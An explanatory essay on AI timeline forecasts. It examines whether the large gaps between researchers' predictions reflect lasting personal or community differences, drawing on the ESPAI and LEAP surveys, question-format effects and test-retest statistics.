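# Whether AI researchers' timeline forecasts reflect stable individual or community differences

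## What a timeline forecast is, and what a stable difference would be

A timeline forecast is a person's stated probabilities for when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. Researchers who follow the field closely give forecasts that are decades apart. A single survey cannot show whether this gap comes from lasting differences between people, from the communities they work in, from the evidence they rely on, or only from the wording of the question.

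Two sets of forecasts from 2026 show how widely current timelines vary. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown in development. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May the median expert on the institute's standing panel forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2050.

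These are dates for different events. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that could replace machine-learning researchers might still fall short in law or accounting. The institute also asked when more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives.

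Different definitions explain some of the 23-year gap, but probably not all of it. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, and gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The median panelist's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The panel also answered half a year before Lifland and colleagues did. Months after the panel answered, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and this estimate shifted the AI Futures group's forecasts more than any other evidence.

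*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), concludes that definitions explain some of the disagreement but leave much of it unexplained. It reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. If this is right, differences between the people themselves remain to be explained.

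### Three bodies of forecasts

Most of the evidence comes from three projects. One is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts runs among researchers who have published at top AI venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and its survey pages. The survey compares groups of respondents across rounds and does not follow individuals. The pool of researchers also changed, because AI Impacts drew on two venues in 2022 and six in 2023.

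The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the 2050 figure, does follow individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and surveys its members repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, chosen as the sort of people policymakers would consult. Only 76 are computer scientists; the others work in industry, economics or policy, so "the median LEAP expert" is not the median AI researcher. The institute also surveys members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

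The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. For four months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made, debated and revised forecasts about catastrophic risks. Some questions were about AI timelines, including one on when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

ESPAI has two definitions of its own. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any *occupation*, people could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL depends only on what people could build, so an occupation could meet the definition while all its workers still had jobs. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

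### One person's curve, and the distance between curves

A full timeline forecast is a curve, *F*(*t*), that gives the probability that the event will have happened by each future year *t*. The curve can never fall, and the median year is where it crosses 50%. It need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may think the event might never happen.

LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation turns the conditional 25% point, 2039, into an overall probability of 20%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Since the panel's conditional 75% point is 2065, a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058. These estimates are rough because they multiply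 medians that may come from different people, but LEAP's 2050 is still a different quantity from an unconditional median in another survey.

ESPAI respondents each give three points on a probability curve, and analysts then fit a full curve to those points. Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the median answers to one version of the HLMI question in 2023 were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The earlier ESPAI analyses fitted a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and so generally cannot pass through all three points. For one respondent who gave 90% at 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that such misfits barely change the combined result, but they matter more in studies of individuals, where it is better to use the raw answers.

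Uncertainty is the width of one person's curve, and disagreement is the distance between different people's curves. The two are easy to confuse because they look alike in print. In the HLMI answers above, the middle respondent's own range, from the 10% point to the 90% point, runs from 5 to 50 years. If we instead take only each respondent's 50% point and order the answers from shortest to longest, the person 15% of the way along said 7 years and the person 85% of the way along said 50. The two ranges are nearly the same, but only the one from 7 to 50 years measures how people differ.

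LEAP's range for AGI, 2039 to 2065, runs from the median year by which experts give a 25% chance of AGI to the median year by which they give a 75% chance, conditional on AGI before 2100. Reading it to mean that a quarter of the experts expect AGI before 2039 and another quarter after 2065 would be the same mistake. A panel of 339 people with identical views could produce this range, and so could a panel split into camps decades apart, if the medians were the same.

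Disagreement shows up when one compares experts' probabilities for a fixed year, or their years for a fixed probability. Adamczewski did the former, merging the answers on HLMI and FAOL. The median expert gave automation by 2048 a 20% probability, but the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60%. On FAOL alone, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so a median curve between the two clusters represents hardly any expert's view.

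One can also put uncertainty and disagreement on a single scale. Suppose person *i* has a curve with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Pool everyone's curves with equal weight and the total variance is

average of σᵢ² + variance of μᵢ

where the left-hand part is uncertainty and the right-hand part disagreement. Making a split of this kind across all the LEAP questions that allowed it, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. That is a lot of disagreement. It is not yet evidence of *stable* disagreement, because the 51% takes in everything that separated people's answers on the day, including whatever would have vanished a month later.

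### What "stable" could mean

Someone who says that researchers differ stably in their timelines may have any of four claims in mind.

1. Persistence: a person who forecasts earlier than colleagues this year will do so again next year, even if everyone's dates have moved meanwhile.
2. Generality: the same person is early, or late, on many different questions about AI.
3. Community: groups of forecasters differ even after one allows for their make-up. If safety researchers are younger than other researchers, and younger people everywhere give earlier dates, the gap between the groups may disappear among people of the same age.
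4. Accuracy: the differences predict who turns out to be right.

People often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another, but each can hold without the others. A researcher who gave the earliest AGI date on a panel ten years running, but the latest date for household robots, would show persistence without generality. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Someone's early AGI forecast may therefore tell us little about their forecast for economic growth, even though the two questions seem related.

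A difference can also be general without being persistent. A person may give early dates for everything in the week after an impressive release, then late dates for everything a year later, after a disappointing one. The person's answers are consistent with each other on each occasion, but their place in the ranking changes between the two.

Lab employees might on average forecast dates five years earlier than academics of the same age and field, even if individuals in both groups change rank from one survey to the next. That gap would be small compared with the decades between individual forecasts. It is equally possible for individuals to differ consistently when their communities do not. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy people, on a panel whose members disagree widely. Those members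 could disagree consistently for reasons unrelated to their professions.

Accuracy is the claim most often taken for granted. A person who has answered "a hundred years" in every survey has been perfectly persistent but may be wrong. The best forecasters in one round may also simply be those who had read the newest evidence, and different people may do best in the next. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, who have a strong record in geopolitics, were among those who underestimated AI progress the most.

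### The parts of an answer

A simple model keeps the claims apart. Take the median year *y* that a person gives to a question on a certain date, and treat it as a sum:

*y* = *w* + *d* + *c* + *p* + *r* + *e*

(answer = question wording + date asked + community + person + person-by-question + noise)

Here *w* is the average answer, given as a year, to a question worded in that way, and each of the other terms moves the answer earlier or later. In an invented example, the wording draws an average answer of 2055. One respondent's answer is 4 years earlier because the survey followed a burst of progress, 5 years earlier because they work at an AI company, and 6 years earlier because of their general tendency as an individual. It is also 3 years later because of their particular doubts about this question, and 2 years later by chance. The survey records only the resulting answer, 2045.

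*Wording* can be by far the largest term. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the aggregate median was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), although the two definitions describe nearly the same thing. Different participants answered each question, but in groups of that size personal differences should mostly cancel out.

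The *date* term is a level shift, a change in the whole group's forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI median moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But AI Impacts widened its pool of venues between the two surveys, so some of the 13 years may be due to the new respondents.

LEAP includes an example of a *community* difference. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed at least 80% of the time, on METR's benchmark, at software tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. These gaps are not adjusted for who is in each group.

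The *person* term is how much earlier or later someone tends to forecast than others in the same community, given the same wording and date. For example, two colleagues at one lab might have the same training and see the same internal results, yet one reliably forecasts six years earlier than the other on every question. The *person-by-question* term covers differences that appear only on certain questions. A roboticist might agree with colleagues about software but consistently add fifteen years for any task that needs hands. *Noise* is the remaining variation, as when someone who answers 2040 on Monday might have answered 2045 on Thursday without learning anything new.

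The model gives everyone the same date term, so if a new system shifts lab employees' forecasts by ten years and economists' by none, the difference is counted as noise unless the analyst adds a term for it. Plain years are also a poor unit because a few respondents give enormous numbers. For the 50% point of FAOL in 2023, Adamczewski lists a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000. Logarithms or ranks are safer than averages of the raw figures.

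The terms that a survey's design can separate determine what the survey can establish. A survey that asks one question once cannot separate *p*, *r* and *e*, so an outlying forecast may reflect a firmly held view or a hasty answer. Asking the same people the same question again later separates *e* from *p* and *r*, but separating *p* from *r* takes several questions, each asked more than once. Persistence on a single question requires *c*, *p* and *r* to be large relative to *e*, while generality requires *c* and *p* to be large relative to *r*. The community claim concerns only *c*, once the analyst has compared like with like. The model cannot measure accuracy because it has no term for the year in which the event happens.

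## Asking the question so that answers can be compared

Wording is the only term in that model that a survey designer controls. To measure its effect, the designer splits a sample at random, gives each part a different version of the question and compares the answers. AI Impacts does this in ESPAI. The survey's results show that wording can move a group's average by decades, but that researchers who answer the same question still disagree widely.

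### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

A survey can collect points on a respondent's probability curve in two formats. A *fixed-years* question asks how likely HLMI is within a given number of years, such as 20. A *fixed-probabilities* question asks how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach a given level, such as 50%. If the respondent has a settled curve *F*(*t*), the format should make no difference, because both answers are points on that curve.

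Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, found that question format affected the answers to every forecasting question in the 2016 survey, with fixed-years questions producing later dates. They knew of no clear guidance on which format gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the results from both.

The raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulates, show how large the effect is. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the median probability was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and averaged them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which put the 50% point 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away for the fixed-years group. Even 34 years was less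 than the combined 2022 figure of 37, so a difference in format cannot explain why forecasts moved earlier between the two surveys.

For 2019 there is a regression estimate. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, analysed forecasts from 296 machine-learning researchers. They asked about a somewhat easier target than ESPAI's HLMI: machines that together outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. They then regressed the logarithm of each person's horizon, the number of years until his or her 50% point, on personal traits and features of the survey. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.570. A difference between logarithms is a ratio between the original numbers, so

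fixed-probabilities horizon ÷ fixed-years horizon = exp(−0.570) ≈ 0.57

A 40-year horizon in the fixed-years format therefore corresponds to about 23 years in the fixed-probabilities format, which is 43% shorter. The paper's text gives the reduction as 57%, but 57% is the part of the horizon that remains. Small log coefficients can be read directly as percentages, since −0.05 means 4.9% shorter, but reading −0.57 as 57% shorter considerably overstates the reduction.

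Format was the only statistically significant predictor in this model; none of the personal traits that Zhang and colleagues measured was significant. Format was less dominant in 2016, when the region where a respondent had studied mattered more.

| Survey | Basis of the comparison | Fixed-probabilities horizon ÷ fixed-years horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Regression coefficient of −0.341 | 0.71 |
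| 2019 | Regression coefficient of −0.570 | 0.57 |
| 2023 | Group horizons of 17 and 34 years | 0.50 |

The ratios fall over time, but this is weak evidence that the effect has grown, because the 2023 figure compares group curves rather than individual answers and the 2019 survey used a different definition.

The direction of the effect may come from the assumptions built into each format. A fixed-probabilities question assumes that the respondent's probability will reach 90% at some point, whereas a fixed-years question lets a sceptic answer 0% for all three years. The dates in a fixed-years question might also suggest to respondents which horizons are reasonable.

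The format can also make a personal tendency appear where none exists. Each respondent gets the same format throughout the survey to reduce confusion, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Someone in the fixed-years group will therefore tend to appear to forecast later dates than someone in the other group on every question, from folding laundry to HLMI. An analyst who pooled the groups and checked whether the same people were late on everything would find a correlation that the format alone could produce. Comparing people only with others who had the same format avoids this problem.

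### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the median forecasts for HLMI and FAOL is larger than the gap between question formats. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023, when the medians were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

Logically, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. If an occupation is a complex task, or a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues make the gap between the two forecasts look less strange than it is by attaching an older definition to the HLMI figure. That definition comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, and it requires machines only to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. A long wait between that milestone and full automation would make sense, but ESPAI's HLMI already requires machines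 to beat human workers at every task.

In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, but put the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher, 109 years away. For respondents who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and about 124 years. AI research is one of the tasks HLMI covers, so its automation cannot come decades after HLMI.

These results suggest that many respondents make up an answer on the spot. If researchers had already worked out when machines would overtake people, they could use that date for either question, and the two averages would be close. Respondents with no date in mind would have to build one from what the question suggested, so a different question could lead them to a different date. Consistent with this, a third of respondents in 2016 said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI would arrive,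 and only 8% said they had thought about it "a great deal". AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

One reasonable reply is that the two questions lead respondents to think about different things. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the FAOL question had just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will naturally give a late date for automating all jobs. Respondents may also have taken "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, or read "full automation of labor" as a claim about adoption, although the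 instructions were to consider only feasibility. On this view, a researcher could hold firm opinions about both questions and give very different dates without contradiction.

The reply probably explains part of the gap, but the 2016 figures count against the version that says respondents put FAOL late only because jobs need physical skill. Respondents also gave a late date for automating AI researchers, whose job needs little physical skill. The gap doesn't show that any individual is inconsistent, because different people answered the two questions. A better test would ask the same people both questions, in random order and with the same preamble.

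### How much of the spread comes from wording

A large gap between group averages may explain little of the disagreement between individuals. Pooling two equal-sized groups whose averages differ by Δ adds Δ²/4 to the variance. In the 2023 answers, the fixed-years format gave a horizon for HLMI twice as long as the fixed-probabilities format did. That makes Δ equal to 0.69 on a natural-log scale, so by this rough calculation the question format adds about 0.12 to the variance.

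Answers also varied among people who were asked the same question. In the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70% of HLMI answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. If the logarithms of those answers follow a bell curve, their variance is about 0.90. If the fixed-years group is about equally spread out, format would then account for 0.12 of the pooled variance of 1.02, or about 12%.

Mixing HLMI and FAOL answers distorts comparisons more. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years and of FAOL within 70. By the same calculation, allowing for the wider spread of FAOL answers, wording accounts for about 27% of the variance in an even mixture of the two.

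Wording is thus a major reason why surveys give different dates, but a smaller reason why people do.

### From three answers to a headline year

Analysts take two steps to turn thousands of ESPAI answers into a single year.

They start by fitting a gamma curve to each person's three points, choosing the curve's two parameters, shape and scale, to minimise the squared errors in probability. This rule treats an error of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere on the curve. Such an error is much worse near certainty, since someone who moves from 99% to 94% has raised the probability that the event will not happen from 1% to 6%. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, which penalises errors near certainty more heavily. In the badly fitting examples he shows from the fixed-probabilities format, the curve passes close to two of the points and misses either the 10% or the 90% point. It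 fits the 50% point, and so the median year, fairly well.

Median years from the fixed-years format are less reliable. The latest date in the HLMI question was 40 years ahead, and the median respondent gave 50% at that point. For everyone who gave less, the median year lies beyond that date, and the shape of the gamma curve determines it. The problem is worse for FAOL, where the latest date was 50 years ahead and the median respondent gave only a 10% chance by then. A gamma curve also always approaches 100%, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it turns a belief that HLMI might never arrive into a very late date. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never", which at least records the belief.

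Analysts have combined the individual curves in different ways. The main ESPAI analyses take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline is the year in which that mean reaches 50%. Zhang and colleagues drew one gamma curve using the median shape and median scale across respondents, because this method is less sensitive to outliers. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year. The choice between mean and median matters most when opinion is lopsided. If three people give 5%, 20% and 95% for the same year, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%.

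The method of combining curves sometimes makes little difference to the headline year. Zhang and colleagues found that their 2019 median year was nearly the same under the mean and median methods, and their reanalysis of the 2016 data gave 2058, compared with 2061 from the mean probability. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey shows a much larger change, partly because he also merged the two questions.

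| Treatment of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, flexible curves, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, compared with 2116 in the published paper. The headline date moves from 2047 to 2073 even though the respondents' answers are the same. The flexible curves, which pass through all three of a person's points, contribute little to this change. Taking the median has a visible effect at the 80% point. The merged date of 2103 is earlier than the date for either question alone, which could not happen if the two sets of probabilities were simply averaged.

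Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and does not claim that 2073 is the right answer. He found that the HLMI date had received far more coverage than the FAOL date, so the usual impression of what AI researchers expect comes from the wording that draws earlier dates. AI Impacts was aware of the problem, and its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes the headline figure as "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers.

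### Questions that the panel will settle

The institute settles some LEAP questions by what the panelists later say, so it can ask about something as vague as "the general level of AI progress". But the answers then combine a forecast about AI with a forecast of what the panel will say.

One such question caused a dispute in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

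Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every colleague chooses "rapid", and that otherwise none will. Another is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" anyway. Both would give an expected share of 23%, although only the first thinks rapid progress is possible.

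The institute changed the wording in its report and in its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Both now state that the average expert expects that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best. A forum writer known as titotal published a full breakdown of the error, and a commenter credits titotal with an important role in the correction.

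Another complaint was that the scenarios had no option for people who expected less than "slow progress". Even in that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that the phrase "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already come about. If so, part of the disagreement about 2030 was about what AI could do in 2025, or about how to read the description.

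LEAP's AGI question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities because a majority of the panel will either agree by a given date or not, and panelists can assign a probability to that. But two panelists with the same expectations about the technology could still give dates years apart if one of them thought the rest of the panel would be slow to agree.

### Checking whether two forecasts are comparable

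An analyst can treat the gap between two people's forecasts as a disagreement about timelines if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Did both people forecast the same event, using the same written definition?
2. Did they make the same assumptions, such as no major disruption to science, or AGI arriving before 2100?
3. Did both answer in the same format? If not, compare each person's rank among others who had that format.
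4. Had both answered the same questions beforehand?
5. Did each person state the number under comparison, rather than a fitted curve supplying it?
6. Will the same evidence settle the question for both, whether that is a machine's performance or a panel's vote?
7. Did they answer at about the same time, with no major AI release in between?

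## Asking the same people again, and about more than one thing

Two forecasts can pass all seven of these checks and still differ only because one researcher felt pessimistic the week they answered. Finding out whether a difference between people lasts requires asking the same people again.

A survey that finds new respondents each time cannot show whether individuals keep the same views, even if its results barely change. Zhang and colleagues reported a median year for HLMI of 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in their own 2019 survey, and wrote that this illustrated "stability in how AI/ML experts think". But the two surveys sampled mostly different people and used different definitions. The medians could have been this close even if every researcher had changed their forecast, provided the changes cancelled out.

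### Why averages cannot show stability

Suppose a survey asks six researchers how many years remain until HLMI, and asks them again a year later. The last column shows the same six answers from the second survey, but assigned to different people.

| Researcher | First answer | A year later | The later answers, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| D | 20 | 9 | 45 |
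| E | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| F | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| Average | 23.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Rank correlation with first answer | | 0.94 | 0.03 |

In the unshuffled case, five of the six researchers have moved to an earlier date. The exception is A, whose wait has dropped from 4 years to 3 only because a year has passed. The average wait has fallen by seven years, so someone looking only at averages would report a large change of opinion. But the order of the six has hardly changed, with only C and D swapping places.

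The rank correlation measures this. If *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks and *n* is the number of people, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1)

C and D each move by one rank, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. A value of 1 means everyone kept the same rank, and a value near 0 means the first ranking does not help predict the second.

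After the shuffle, F's forecast has gone from 60 years to 5, and D's from 20 years to 45. Rank-order stability is gone, but the average, median and spread are unchanged, so no table of group results could show the difference.

### How much of an answer lasts

Ranks ignore the size of a change. Swapping places with someone one year away counts as much as swapping with someone thirty years away. The intraclass correlation takes size into account. In the model of an answer set out earlier, three terms belong lastingly to a person who answers a given question: community, general tendency and particular doubts about that question. Let *B* be the variance of their sum across people, and *E* the variance of the noise. Then

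intraclass correlation = *B* ÷ (*B* + *E*)

With two rounds of answers, an analyst can estimate it by dividing the covariance between the rounds by the average variance within a round. For the logarithms of the invented answers above, the estimate is 0.98 before the shuffle and 0.11 after.

This version compares each person with the average of the same round, so it ignores any shift in the average between rounds. Another common version counts that shift as disagreement and gives 0.91 for the same unshuffled answers. Testing whether people keep their positions relative to one another requires the version that ignores the shift.

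Noise makes people look less stable than they are. Suppose that researchers' underlying views never change at all, but that 40% of the variance in what they write down is noise. Their answers in two rounds will then correlate at 0.6. Noise also weakens the link between answers to two different questions:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ICC₁ × ICC₂)

where ICC₁ and ICC₂ are the intraclass correlations of the two questions. If both are 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 will show up as 0.3.

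Researchers need a third round to tell noisy answers from real changes of mind, because both lower the correlation between two rounds. If views are fixed and answers are noisy, the first and third rounds will correlate as well as the first and second do, say at 0.6. If people answer precisely but their views drift, the correlation will fall with time, perhaps from 0.8 between neighbouring rounds to 0.64 between the first and third.

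Murphy and colleagues split LEAP forecasts into 51% disagreement and 49% uncertainty. The 49% comes from the width of the range that each person gave on one occasion, so the split isn't an intraclass correlation, although it looks like one. A panelist who gave the same wide range every year would have a lot of uncertainty but no noise from year to year.

### The researchers asked in 2016 and 2019

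To their knowledge, Zhang and colleagues were the first to resurvey the respondents of an AI forecasting survey. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. They received 84 replies and, after exclusions, could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts to their 2016 forecasts. These 49 saw the same definition of HLMI and the same question format both times.

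| Group | Measure | 2016 | 2019 | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 49 | Aggregate median year | 2062 | 2076 | 0.10 or 0.11, depending on the test |
| 27 with fixed probabilities | Median wait for a 50% chance | 47 years | 40 years | 0.86 |
| 22 with fixed years | Median chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% | 0.03 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had systematically changed. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the 14-year shift for the whole panel is not significant. The result for the fixed-years group is significant, but its *p*-value before rounding is 0.026, which would narrowly miss the threshold of 0.025 set by a standard correction for testing two groups.

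Answers to the two question formats moved in opposite directions. Someone who held to a fixed date should have shortened the wait by about three years between the surveys. The median wait in the fixed-probabilities group fell by seven years, which moves the date from about 2063 to 2059. In the fixed-years group, "within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second, so a person with an unchanged view should have given a slightly higher probability in 2019. The median fell by more than half. Most of this group gave HLMI well under a 50% chance at the latest date they were asked about, so the aggregate of 2076 depends partly on fitted curves.

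Each of these tests checks whether the answers moved in a particular direction or whether the group's combined curve changed, so the 0.86 is not evidence that the 27 people kept their views. The test could have given a similar result if half of them had shifted their forecasts earlier by a decade and the other half had shifted theirs later by a decade.

The same 27 people answered both times, and their mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 453 years to 125. That is an average drop of 328 years per person, so at least one person must have cut their answer by at least that much. The mean wait for a 90% chance fell from 11,315 years to 625. A few enormous answers dominate these means.

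Each panel member also forecast the same milestones they had received in 2016. Few people received each milestone, so some rows in the supplement cover only one researcher. In 2016, one of these researchers gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam Competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, within 200 years. In 2019, the same researcher said 5 years. Another's forecast for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list went from 50 years to 70. The 2016 question asked when a milestone would be feasible, and the 2019 question asked when someone would achieve it publicly. That change could explain a later answer, but not the first researcher's move from 200 years to 5.

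Two researchers forecast in 2016 and again in 2019 how many years it would take AI to routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. They answered 10 and 50 years the first time, and 3.5 and 40 years the second. The published figures don't show whether the same researcher was more optimistic both times, which would make their order stable. If they swapped places, one went from 10 years to 40 and the other from 50 to 3.5.

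Zhang and colleagues do not report the correlation between individuals' HLMI forecasts in 2016 and 2019, so their study cannot settle whether researchers keep their rank from one survey to the next. Even a reported correlation would have been imprecise. With the 27 people in the fixed-probabilities group, a correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8.

It is also hard to know how well the 49 represent the field. Of the people who replied, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, and in 2016 researchers educated in Asia had given much earlier dates for HLMI. If the panel covers a narrower range of opinion than the field does, its correlation will be lower than the field's. But people willing to answer a second survey may have thought about the subject more and have more settled views, which would raise the correlation.

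#### A correlation that can be recovered

The published figures do allow an estimate of individual stability for one related opinion, whether the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity would be good or bad. Both surveys asked about this, and Zhang and colleagues scored the answers from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good). The average among the 68 people who answered in both years barely changed, from 0.478 in 2016 to 0.472 in 2019.

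The individuals were less steady. Multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of people gives the approximate spread of the answers behind it. By this method, the 2016 answers had a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the changes in each person's answer had one of about 0.76. If the answers were equally spread out in both years, then

variance of the changes = 2 × variance of the answers × (1 − correlation)

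The standard deviation of the changes would be zero if nobody had changed their answer, and about 1.0 if the 2019 answers were unrelated to the 2016 ones. The observed standard deviation implies a correlation of about 0.4, but with only 68 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

So people who viewed HLMI favourably in 2016 tended to do so again in 2019, but many people's views shifted relative to others' even though the average stayed the same. Two rounds cannot show how much of this movement was noise and how much was reconsideration. Opinions about whether HLMI will be good may also be more or less stable than opinions about when it will arrive.

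#### A chance of a third answer

ESPAI's main results compare groups, but the 2022 round also included a matched panel. AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before instead of a new random selection. Anyone who took part all three times would have given the three answers needed to distinguish noise from drift. That group is bound to be small, since only 49 people had usable answers for both 2016 and 2019.

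Murphy and colleagues identified no other repeated samples of AI experts before LEAP.

### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP follows far more people. In its first survey, in summer 2025, the panel forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the writer and forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (technology of the century), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist divides 100% among levels 5 to 10, and the probability-weighted average of the levels is the panelist's *expected level*. Someone who puts half on level 7 and half on level 8 has an expected level of 7.5.

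The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question again in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. It reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more than that.

Whether this is evidence that most people hold stable views depends on how far apart the panelists were to begin with. The average expected level was close to 8 among experts and a little lower among superforecasters, so most individual answers could plausibly have fallen between 7 and 9. If a panel's answers were spread evenly over that range in both rounds, and each member's second answer had no connection with the first, 75% of members would still stay within one point by chance.

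The 74% therefore cannot establish stability unless we also know how much people's answers differ. If the changes follow a bell curve, 74% of people will stay within one point when the standard deviation of the changes is about 0.89. The formula used above for the 68 researchers then gives a correlation that depends on the standard deviation of the answers.

| Standard deviation of panelists' expected levels | Correlation between rounds implied by the 74% |
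|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 |

We can guess which row is closest. In 2026, the average expert put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. With an average expected level of 8.06, these figures imply a total variance of about 1.3 in the pooled forecast. If half of that came from disagreement between people, as it did across LEAP's early questions, the standard deviation would be about 0.8 and the correlation about 0.4. This estimate rests on several assumptions, but the institute has the paired answers and could calculate the actual correlation.

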